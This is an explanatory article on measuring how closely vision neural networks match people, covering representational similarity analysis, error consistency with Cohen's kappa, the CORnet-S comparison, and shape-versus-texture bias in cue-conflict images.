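# When models match human representations but not human decisions, and the reverse

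## Levels at which a model can agree with people

Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers compare artificial neural networks with people. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between those units until the program does its task well. Some researchers record the activity inside a network and compare it with brain recordings. Others compare which objects the network and people treat as similar, which category each picks for a given photograph, or which photographs each gets wrong. Each comparison yields a score, and a model that scores high on any of them may be called "human-like".

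The scores measure different things. If a model is human-like by one of them, what we can expect of its decision on a new item depends on which score that is and on the kind of item.

### Representation, readout and decision boundary

When a network processes a photograph, each unit in each layer takes on some level of activity. The list of these levels in one layer, one number per unit, is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Brains have representations too, but researchers can observe them only as the firing rates of neurons near an electrode or as the signal from small blocks of tissue (voxels) in a scanner. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats each pattern of activity as a point in a space. The space has one axis per unit or neuron, so a layer of 500 units has a 500-dimensional space. Photographs that produce similar activity lie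 close together, and the distances between all the points make up the geometry of the representation.

A geometry produces a decision only through a readout, a rule that turns a point into an answer such as "dog" or "cat". A common readout is the linear classifier, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the sum exceeds a threshold and another if it doesn't. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) points out that a single neuron could plausibly compute such a weighted sum. The sum projects all the points onto a single line through the space, so a difference between two items at right angles to that line has no effect on the answer, however large it is.

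The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a system switches from one category to another. For a linear classifier, these are the inputs whose weighted sum equals the threshold. Because the boundary consists of inputs rather than activity patterns, we can compare the boundaries of two systems, such as a person and a network, even if they have nothing in common internally.

We learn little about the geometry of a system's representations from the fact that it can tell two categories apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketch several arrangements of dark and light dots in which a straight line separates the two shades. The dots form two tight clusters in one arrangement, a single cloud that the line cuts through in another, and two parallel rows in a third, with each dark dot facing a light one across the gap. A linear classifier could sort the dots perfectly in all of these, although a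 dot's nearest neighbors are quite different in each.

### Four levels of agreement

A model can agree with people in its internal geometry, in similarity judgments, in category choices, and in its errors on particular items. Agreement in internal geometry means that items the model represents similarly also produce similar activity in some area of the human brain, and items it represents differently produce different activity there. Testing this requires brain recordings, and the result depends on which model layer and brain area the researcher picks.

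Researchers can use similarity judgments to compare a model's representations with people's without a brain scanner. People rate how alike two objects are, or pick the odd one out of three, and the researcher checks whether distances inside the model predict their answers. Psychologists also infer a hidden geometry from such judgments. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic tool, multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space so that the ones people judge similar end up close together. However, a similarity judgment is still a response produced by some readout. Someone asked whether a whale is more like a shark or a cow must first decide what kind of similarity matters, and the same geometry could support either answer.

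For category choices, the usual measure is behavioral agreement, or how often the model gives the response that people give to the same item. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on how vision models group visual elements, defines it as the proportion of items on which the model's response matches the human target. In the paper's silhouette task, the target is the most common answer among ten observers, whether or not it is correct. If most observers take the silhouette of a bear for a dog, a model that answers "bear" is counted as accurate but not as agreeing with people.

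People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a model's agreement score means little without a human ceiling, the level of agreement among people. Suppose seven of ten observers label an item "dog" and three label it "bear". A model that answers "dog" matches the majority, but it matches a randomly chosen observer only 70% of the time, which is the best any answer can do. Two different observers picked at random match each other about 53% of the time (48 of the 90 possible ordered pairs). A model can therefore agree with the majority more often than a typical person does. The ceiling and the model's score have to use the same target, because comparing a score against the majority with a ceiling computed from pairs of individuals makes the model look better than it is.

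A model and a person agree in errors when they get the same items right and the same items wrong. In one respect this is coarser than agreement in category choices, because it ignores which wrong answer each gave. If a picture shows a bear and the model answers "dog" while the person answers "wolf", their choices differ but their errors match. This level is still useful because two systems with equal accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures. The usual measure, error consistency, measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

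Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) reason in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks give different outputs, then either their final classification layers differ or their representations differ somewhere earlier. But two networks can also reach the same outputs from quite different representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that put a list in the same order by different steps. Identical representations with identical readouts must give identical outputs, but the usual measures of representational similarity also give perfect scores to representations that differ considerably.

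### How representational similarity analysis works

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a widely used way to measure agreement in geometry. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method because comparing a network with a brain directly requires knowing which unit in the network corresponds to which neuron or voxel, and there is usually no good way to find out. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances instead of activity.

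The researcher shows the same items to both systems and records the pattern of activity for each item. Within each system, the researcher then computes how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of items, which produces a table with one row and one column per item. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic version of this table as symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal because an item doesn't differ from itself. A set of N items therefore yields N(N − 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 15 for six items and 4,950 for a hundred. The researcher lists these entries from each table in the same order and correlates the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the dissimilarities in the two systems rise and fall together without exception.

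Researchers can measure dissimilarity as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two points, or as 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, a popular option that ignores the overall level of activity. For the final comparison, they often prefer a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from most to least alike. To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, they shuffle the item labels many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as high.

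Linear prediction of neural data, the main alternative to RSA, fits weights that turn the model's activity into a prediction of each neuron's or voxel's response, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. Fitted weights can amplify a faint signal, whereas RSA uses the distances unchanged. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another that does the reverse. The two systems are identical under regression but very dissimilar under RSA.

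### An example with four items

In a simple example, four items have the two-coordinate representations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are the corners of a square. If the first coordinate stands for size and the second for color, the items are a large red object, a large blue one, a small red one and a small blue one.

Two observers share this geometry exactly, so the RSA correlation between their distance tables is 1. Both answer a yes-or-no question about each item. The first observer answers yes when the first coordinate is positive, which is true of the two large objects. The second answers yes when the second coordinate is positive, which is true of the two red objects. They agree on the large red object (both yes) and the small blue one (both no) but disagree on the other two, which gives 2 of 4, about the agreement expected by chance.

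The distance tables could not have revealed this, because swapping the two coordinates leaves every distance unchanged, as does any rotation or reflection of the square. RSA with Euclidean distances therefore cannot distinguish the second observer from someone who applies the first observer's rule to a square flipped about its diagonal. The shared geometry does rule out a little, since a linear readout of this square can produce only 14 of the 16 possible sets of yes-or-no answers to the four items. For example, no straight boundary can separate large red and small blue from the other two, because each pair sits at opposite corners.

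Now the reverse. A model keeps only the first coordinate, so it registers size and nothing about color, and it answers yes when that coordinate is positive. It agrees with the first observer on 4 of 4 items. The distances tell a different story:

| Pair of items | Distance for the first observer | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Large red, large blue | 2 | 0 |
| Large red, small red | 2 | 2 |
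| Large red, small blue | 2.83 | 2 |
| Large blue, small red | 2.83 | 2 |
| Large blue, small blue | 2 | 2 |
| Small red, small blue | 2 | 0 |

To compute the correlation, we subtract each column's mean (2.28 and 1.33) from its entries, multiply the two deviations in each row, and add the products, which gives about 1.10. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared deviations, about 2.21, to get 0.5. The rank correlation is also 0.5, since each column holds only two different values.

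Which of these agreements is worth more depends on which question is asked next. As long as the question is about size, the model will keep matching the first observer on new objects of any color, despite its mediocre RSA score. If the question changes to "is it red?", the first observer can answer from the same representation with a new readout, but no readout would let the model answer, because its representation puts large red and large blue objects at the same point.

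### Ordinary, unfamiliar and borderline items

In the example the rules are known, but with a real model researchers have only a finite set of answers, and many different boundaries fit the same answers. Another system might have the full square and answer yes if the first coordinate plus half the second is positive. The sums for the four items are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so it would answer exactly as the first observer does, and its geometry would match too. Its boundary would be tilted, however, so it might answer differently from the first observer on a fifth item, depending on where the item falls.

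An ordinary new item, drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones, might be another large blue object at (0.9, −1.1). The first observer answers yes, and the tilted rule gives 0.35, which is also a yes. Agreement on a large sample of tested items is good evidence of agreement on new items like this one.

Observers who agree on the test items may disagree on items from an unfamiliar distribution. An object at (1, −3) is as large as the large ones in the test but far bluer than anything in it. The first observer, who judges only by size, answers yes, while the tilted rule gives −0.5, which means no. Klabunde and colleagues warn about such cases, noting that high agreement may come from easy inputs and that unfamiliar ones tend to amplify differences. An unfamiliar combination of features can also produce disagreement, even without an extreme value. If the original test had contained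 only large red and small blue objects, an observer who goes by size and one who goes by color would have agreed on everything, then disagreed on the first large blue object. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise this worry about natural photographs, where shape and texture are strongly correlated, so systems that rely on different features can look more alike than they are.

A borderline item is one whose category people disagree or are unsure about, though it can be familiar in every other way. An object at (0.3, −1) is an everyday blue and middling in size. The first observer only just answers yes, and another person with a slightly higher cutoff for "large" would answer no. The tilted rule gives −0.2, so its answer is also no. Small differences in where two systems place the boundary decide the answer for this object, but they don't affect items far from the boundary.

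It is also less clear what agreement on a borderline item should mean. If people split six to four, a model that always gives the majority answer matches the most common response but misses the split. A model whose answers split in roughly the same proportion would be closer to people in one sense, but scoring behavioral agreement against the majority doesn't measure this. Sometimes a borderline item also has no correct answer, so agreement in errors is undefined. An overall score can hide disagreement on borderline items. If 5 of 100 test items are borderline, a model can disagree with the majority on all five and still reach 95% agreement.

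## A network that predicts brain activity well but makes different errors from people

In 2019 Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues built CORnet-S, a vision network designed mainly to do well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the neural recordings and behavior of primates. Most vision networks of the time were feedforward, meaning that activity passes through their layers once. CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its layers feed their output back into themselves for several rounds. It set a new high on Brain-Score while still correctly classifying 73.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers commonly use to train and test vision networks. Its builders called it "the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the series of brain areas that handles object recognition.

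Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, then checked whether CORnet-S gets the same images wrong as people do. It mostly does not, and its score was almost identical to an ordinary feedforward network's. Later work has weakened some of their conclusions, partly because of the formula they used.

### Calculating kappa

To measure error consistency, a researcher shows two observers the same images, marks each answer right or wrong, and calculates the observed overlap, which is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong.

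Accurate observers overlap a good deal by chance. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, both are right on a share pq of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives:

expected overlap = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On silhouettes, for example, the ten people in the 2020 study had an average accuracy of 0.75, and ResNet-50, a widely used feedforward network, reached 0.54. By chance, a typical person and the network would both be right on 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.405 of the images and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.115, so the expected overlap is 0.52. Suppose, for illustration, that the observed overlap is 0.60. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between raters, divides the excess over chance by the distance between chance and perfect overlap:

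kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 0 means that the overlap is at chance level, and a kappa of 1 means that the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Negative values mean that the overlap is below chance. Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. If two observers are each right on 95% of the images and never fail on the same one, they still overlap on 90% of the images, but kappa is about −0.05.

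Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. A person who gets 75 of 100 images right and a network that gets 54 right must differ on at least 21 images, even if the network is right only where the person is. The observed overlap is then at most 0.79 and kappa at most 0.56. Only observers with equal accuracies can reach a kappa of 1. If the person gets every image right, the observed and expected overlap both equal the network's accuracy, so kappa is 0 unless the network is also perfect, in which case the formula divides zero by zero.

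Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain intermediate values of kappa with a hypothetical second observer who, on some images, copies whether the first is right or wrong. On the rest, the second observer is right or wrong at random, with the same overall accuracy as the first. Kappa then equals the share of images on which the second observer copies. If the accuracies differ, kappa equals that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the silhouette example, with the network copying the person, the factor is 0.78, so a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to copying on about 21% of the images.

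### CORnet-S and ten people

The comparison with CORnet-S used 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people had classified all of them in an earlier experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers converted their output to the same 16 categories. For "dog", they averaged the probabilities that a network gave to all of ImageNet's dog breeds. They did the same for the other categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

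| Pair of observers | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The highest kappa between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest kappa between any two people. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher than both, but the difference is too small to mean much. With 1,280 images, the margin of error on a kappa this low is about 0.03 for a single person, and averaging over ten people reduces it only somewhat, because all ten comparisons use the same network's answers.

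Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also tested sixteen feedforward networks on the cue-conflict images, on 160 line drawings and on 160 silhouettes. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks of different design with 121 and 18 layers. Networks with better ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. On ordinary photographs, for which only two people had provided answers, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that the consistency between them is little above chance.

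Much of the gap between 0.331 and 0.066 follows from accuracy alone. The study's table of accuracies counts the object's shape as the correct answer. By that standard, the ten people were right on an average of 77.5% of the cue-conflict images, and CORnet-S on 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, so CORnet-S reached a little over half the maximum. The accuracy gap is a real difference in behavior, because people usually name the shape and the network usually doesn't. But kappa is meant to add information beyond accuracy, and it can add little when it ranges only from 0 to 0.12. The researchers also tested a network trained to rely much more on shape, and its kappa with people was higher, at 0.195.

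The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem. Both were right on 18% of the images, so their accuracies didn't force their kappa up or down.

### An earlier behavioral test on which CORnet-S did well

Brain-Score already included a behavioral comparison at the level of single images, from Rajalingham and colleagues (2018), and CORnet-S had scored very well on it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes the task. An altered image of an object appears for 100 milliseconds, and a person, a macaque monkey or a network then picks which of two objects the image showed. Rajalingham and colleagues reported that the six networks they studied diverged significantly from primates on this test.

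According to Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, the 2018 analysis pooled all participants' answers before comparing them with a model. Pooling produces a success rate for each image, so researchers can check whether the images that are hard for one group are also hard for another. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* makes this kind of comparison and reports an image-by-image correlation of 0.77 between macaques and people.

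The correlation between people's and a model's success rates can be high while kappa is close to zero. Suppose people's chances of being right on four images are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and a model's are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The correlation is 1 because the model's chance is 50 percentage points lower on every image. But on single trials, one person and the model are both right or both wrong 40% of the time, against 37.5% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.04.

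This is partly because the model's accuracy is low, which a correlation doesn't account for, and partly because individual answers are noisy. Two people who both had the first set of success rates would get a kappa of only about 0.07 with each other, because each makes random mistakes on some trials. Pooling removes most of this noise, but kappa includes it, so the human ceiling for kappa is well below 1.

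The tasks differed too. An observer who guesses is right half the time with two options but only about 6% of the time with 16, so the gap between a weak observer and a strong one can be much wider with 16. The 2018 task also didn't include images in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, which is where people and ImageNet-trained networks differ most. CORnet-S could therefore tend to make errors on the same ordinary objects as people and still choose differently when shape and texture conflicted.

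### Fifty-two networks on 17 kinds of altered images

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They recorded 85,120 trials from 90 people and tested 52 networks on the same images. Five of the 17 datasets contained sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs restyled as paintings. The other 12 contained photographs altered by changes such as added noise, lower contrast or rotation, in most cases in graded steps. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories.

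By then the best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the datasets. Training data made the largest difference. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than the same kinds of network trained on the roughly one million images in ImageNet.

Averaged over all 17 datasets, a substantial gap in error consistency remained, but the results differed between two groups of datasets. On twelve, networks were more accurate than people, the gap was large, and the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and networks trained on very large datasets came much closer to the human level. On sketches, Geirhos and colleagues found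 the first networks whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

The network with the highest error consistency was CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. The researchers found no single reason for its score. A large dataset can't be enough, because Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images and was far more accurate than people, yet scored poorly on error consistency. ResNet-50 did not become more robust when it was retrained on labels produced by CLIP, or when it was trained with CLIP's method of matching images to text.

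They had more success explaining why networks resemble one another. Networks trained on the same images may pick up the same shortcuts, features that happen to separate the classes in that dataset. If so, two networks with the same design trained on different datasets should share fewer errors than two networks with different designs trained on the same dataset, and this is what they found.

We would expect both patterns in the human data partly because of the limits on kappa. Where people are more accurate than networks, improving a network brings its accuracy closer to theirs and raises the highest kappa it can reach. Where networks are more accurate, further improvement widens the gap and lowers that limit. As Klein and colleagues note, a network that is more accurate than people can look less similar to them simply because it is more accurate. Kappa therefore can't separate more human-like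 errors from a more human-like number of errors, though this doesn't show that the improvement on sketches and silhouettes was an artifact.

### Uncertainty and the number of trials

The 2021 comparison ranked networks by average kappa but did not estimate how much the ranking would change with a different sample of images. Klein and colleagues estimated this by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing a new set of trials from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, recalculating kappa, and repeating the process thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

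The intervals were wide even with 400 trials. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, they still spanned about 0.2, roughly the difference between people and networks in the 2021 data. They were wider for observers with accuracies near 0 or 1. With few trials, the estimated kappa was also too low on average for these observers, because in some random samples one observer makes no errors or only errors, and kappa is then 0.

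Applied to the 2021 data, the method confirmed that people are more consistent with one another than any network is with people, but it did not confirm most of the differences between networks. Averaging over 17 datasets made the scores fairly stable, but each network's interval still overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. The overall order was more stable. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. A tau of 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, although the paper gives 88%, which is tau itself.

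Brain-Score now uses the 2021 data as one of its behavioral tests, so Klein and colleagues estimated intervals for the 30 networks with the highest error consistency on that test. Because Brain-Score doesn't store the networks' individual answers, the researchers had to simulate those answers with the copying model. A version of CLIP was clearly first, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

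They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, choosing images on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%, and always reporting confidence intervals. The 2020 comparison between CORnet-S and people had enough trials, but CORnet-S's accuracy was 18%, far below the recommended level. The experiments with line drawings and silhouettes had 160 trials per person, far fewer than recommended.

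If the networks being compared differ in accuracy, Klein and colleagues also recommend using images that people get right half the time. The mismatch factor then equals 1, and kappa equals the copied share of responses whatever the network's accuracy. This is hard to combine with a target of 75%, so an experimenter has to choose between a precise kappa and one that is comparable across networks.

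### The objection from decision variables

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, raise a more basic objection to kappa. They start from signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual choice. An observer deciding between "cat" and "dog" forms a decision variable, a number that is higher the more doglike the image seems, and answers "dog" if it exceeds a criterion. Two observers can have closely matching decision variables and still make different errors because their criteria differ, and they can have equal accuracy with decision variables that are nearly unrelated. Kappa uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it cannot separate the similarity of the decision variables from the placement of the criteria.

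A gap in accuracy between people and a network can make kappa understate how much evidence they share. Qian and colleagues prove that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). On the 2020 line drawings, people averaged 0.87 and ResNet-50 reached 0.14. The difference of 0.73 limits kappa to about 0.05, regardless of which images each got wrong.

A biased readout can make kappa too high. In an extreme case, two networks answer "bird" for every image in a set of 160, with ten images from each of 16 categories. Both are right on the ten birds and wrong on the other 150 images, so their kappa is 1, even though their answers don't depend on the images.

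Qian and colleagues found a milder version of this in the line-drawing data. Averaging the probabilities of ImageNet classes made the networks heavily favor certain categories and lowered their accuracy. Training a new linear classifier on each network's penultimate layer instead raised accuracy, reduced the bias, and significantly lowered the kappa between networks.

The original readout has some advantages. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann refer to a mathematical argument that averaging is the optimal way to combine the class probabilities. The readout also uses the answers that the network was trained to give, and a bias in those answers is part of the network's behavior. A newly fitted classifier measures what decisions the network's representation could support, which is the wrong thing to measure if the goal is to predict the finished network's output.

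Qian and colleagues compare the evidence directly by calculating a decision variable correlation. For each pair of categories, they reduce an observer's activity patterns to 25 dimensions and find the line through that space that best separates the two categories. An image's position along this line is its decision variable. They correlate two observers' decision variables within each category separately, which tests, for example, whether the cats that look most doglike to one observer also look most doglike to the other. They average the results over all categories and pairs. Because recordings are noisy, they split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divide the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer.

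The data were recordings of about 100 neurons each in V4 and IT, two areas of the ventral visual stream, from two macaques passively viewing 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The decision variable correlation between the monkeys was about 0.57. It averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower values (a correlation of −0.70). Recordings from another monkey in a separate dataset showed the same trend. The decision variable correlation was also lower for networks trained on larger datasets (0.24) and for networks trained to resist adversarial images (0.27), which have tiny changes designed to cause errors.

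Qian and colleagues also calculated kappa on these data, using a fitted classifier to produce "decisions" for both the monkeys and the networks. Kappa was 0.22 between monkeys, and averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.23 between networks. On average, a network was thus about 60% as consistent with a monkey as two monkeys were with each other, while CORnet-S was 20% as consistent with a person as two people were with each other.

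These figures have weaknesses too. The monkeys made no choices, so their decisions are the output of a classifier applied to a small sample of neurons. The images were also fairly simple. Raw pixel values, without any network, gave decision variable correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, which suggests that part of the 0.29 reflects obvious differences between the pictures.

### Which of the original conclusions hold

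The best-supported conclusion from 2020 is that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people. It held for all 52 networks in 2021, and still held after confidence intervals were calculated. The monkey data also support it, using a measure that accuracy gaps and biased criteria don't affect. The claim that networks' consistency with people is barely above chance has much weaker support, because on the cue-conflict images and line drawings most of that result followed from the networks' low accuracy.

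How alike networks seem compared with people depends on the readout. Networks share far more errors with one another than people do when the readout uses averaged class probabilities, but with fitted classifiers on the monkey data, they are about as consistent with one another as two monkeys are.

CORnet-S's kappa of 0.711 with ResNet-50 may partly reflect a shared preference for certain categories. Qian and colleagues did not test CORnet-S, so we don't know how a different readout would affect that number. The kappa does not affect the narrower finding that, with equal accuracy and the same readout, CORnet-S matched people's errors on cue-conflict images no better than ResNet-50 did, despite its higher Brain-Score.

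Researchers disagree about whether more training data makes a network's errors more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that it did on some datasets, but Qian and colleagues suspect that the scores improved because the accuracy gaps between networks and people shrank. Both results could be correct, since Qian and colleagues' evidence comes from monkeys viewing rendered objects, while the 2021 evidence comes from people viewing sketches, silhouettes and similar images. A direct test would use sketches that people and networks classify with about equal accuracy, with enough sketches to keep the confidence intervals narrow.

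## Images that pair the shape of one object with the texture of another

The comparison between CORnet-S and people used cue-conflict images. A typical one has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. An observer who answers "cat" has used shape, while "elephant" indicates texture. An ordinary photograph of a cat would not distinguish the two kinds of observer, because both would answer "cat".

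Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced these cue-conflict images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The results suggested that networks trained on ImageNet mostly go by texture, whereas many researchers had assumed that CNNs recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Later researchers found plenty of shape information inside the same networks, and more recent critics dispute both the images and the score computed from them.

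### How the images and the score work

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, it was often a picture filled with bottles. They kept only photographs that four networks all classified correctly, so that a network wouldn't misclassify a combined image just because it couldn't recognize one of the source photographs.

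They combined the photographs by style transfer, which uses a trained network to give one image the look of another. A program gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image so that it produces nearly the same activity in the network's deeper layers as the object photograph, which keeps the main contours in place. The program also makes the new image match the texture photograph's Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of the network's features tends to be active together. The table doesn't record where in the image the features are active, so it can capture an elephant's wrinkles but not its outline. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, 80 per category.

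The score counts only the answers that name one of the two source categories:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An observer who answers "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 10 times and something else 60 times has a shape bias of 30/40, or 75%, because the 60 other answers are not counted.

### The first experiment and stylized training

The ten people from the CORnet-S comparison answered by clicking one of 16 icons. The instructions favored neither shape nor texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

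| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 81% |

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both, but such images look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images were meant to avoid that problem by staying closer to the statistics of natural photographs.

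The last row of the table comes from a network with the same design as the standard ResNet-50 but trained on different images. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of about 79,000. This mostly preserved contours, but texture no longer predicted the category. To check this, they used networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct ImageNet label was among such a network's top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. They also used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the retrained network hadn't been trained on the particular style of the test images.

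Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the texture bias can't be a fixed consequence of the network's design. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without using paintings. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it, and a small crop often contains an animal's fur but not its outline. With larger crops, color distortion, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also trained networks from scratch on large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least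 as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

### Shape information in networks that answer by texture

A low shape bias could mean that a network's representation contains little information about shape, or that the readout doesn't use the information that is there. To distinguish these possibilities, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, then trained new linear classifiers on the activity in particular layers. Some classifiers learned to decode the shape category of a cue-conflict image, and others its texture category. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%.

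| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own answer names the shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Network's own answer names the texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| New classifier names the shape | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| New classifier names the texture | 65.6% | 80.9% |

The decoding figures come from AlexNet's convolutional layers and from the last stage of ResNet-50 before its final pooling step. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, even though the network more often classified images by texture.

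Shape became harder to decode in later layers. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, and after ResNet-50's pooling step, which averages each feature's activity over all positions and so discards where in the image the feature occurred. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the classification layers remove shape information.

If we count everything after the convolutional layers as the readout, much of the texture bias lies in the readout. Replacing the old classifier with a new one yields shape answers on most images from the same frozen representation, much as two observers with identical geometry gave different answers in the four-item example. In ImageNet photographs, cat shapes appear with cat fur, so a readout can ignore most of the shape information and lose little accuracy. Training could therefore produce a readout that relies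 on texture. The new classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images, where texture doesn't predict the shape label.

The decoding results are also limited because the new classifiers were trained on other images of the same kind, while the network's own readout was not. Each percentage is the highest that the classifier reached at any point in training. A high score shows that a suitable readout could recover the shape, but a decodable feature can still account for little of a layer's activity.

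### Totals that the ratio hides

Suppose one network gives 40 shape answers and 40 texture answers to the 1,280 images, and another gives 600 of each. Both have a shape bias of 50%, but the first names one of the two source categories on about 6% of the images, and the second on about 94%.

Random guessing gives a shape bias of around 50%, more than twice ResNet-50's score. An observer who picks among 16 categories at random will name the shape on about 80 of the 1,280 images and the texture on about 80. Anything that pushes a texture-biased network towards guessing should therefore raise its shape bias.

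Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, may have found a case of this. They reduced the precision of the numbers stored inside ResNets from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape preference on cue-conflict images increased. Kim and colleagues also measured responses to shape and texture separately, on a new set of images, and found that both weakened as precision fell.

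Hermann and colleagues' separate totals for shape and texture show the same problem in a less extreme form. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, then fitted new classification layers. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on labels in the usual way. It named the shape only slightly more often (14.2% of images against 13.5%), but it named the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%). If it had named textures as often as the standard network, its shape bias would have been about 23%, so nearly all of the apparent gain in shape use came from naming fewer textures.

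By contrast, the network with a shape bias of 62.2% learned to name the shape in more images. Its shape answers rose from 11.7% of the images to 38.3%, while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

### A high shape bias without the same choices as people

Shape bias also doesn't reflect which images an observer gets right. If two observers each name the shape on 960 of the 1,280 images and never name the texture, both have a shape bias of 100%. But if they miss entirely different sets of 320 images, they are both right or both wrong on only half the images, compared with the 62.5% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.33.

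Real networks show a milder version of this. In an appendix to the 2020 error-consistency study, Geirhos and colleagues compared shape bias with kappa for networks trained on different amounts of stylized data.

| Network's shape bias | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

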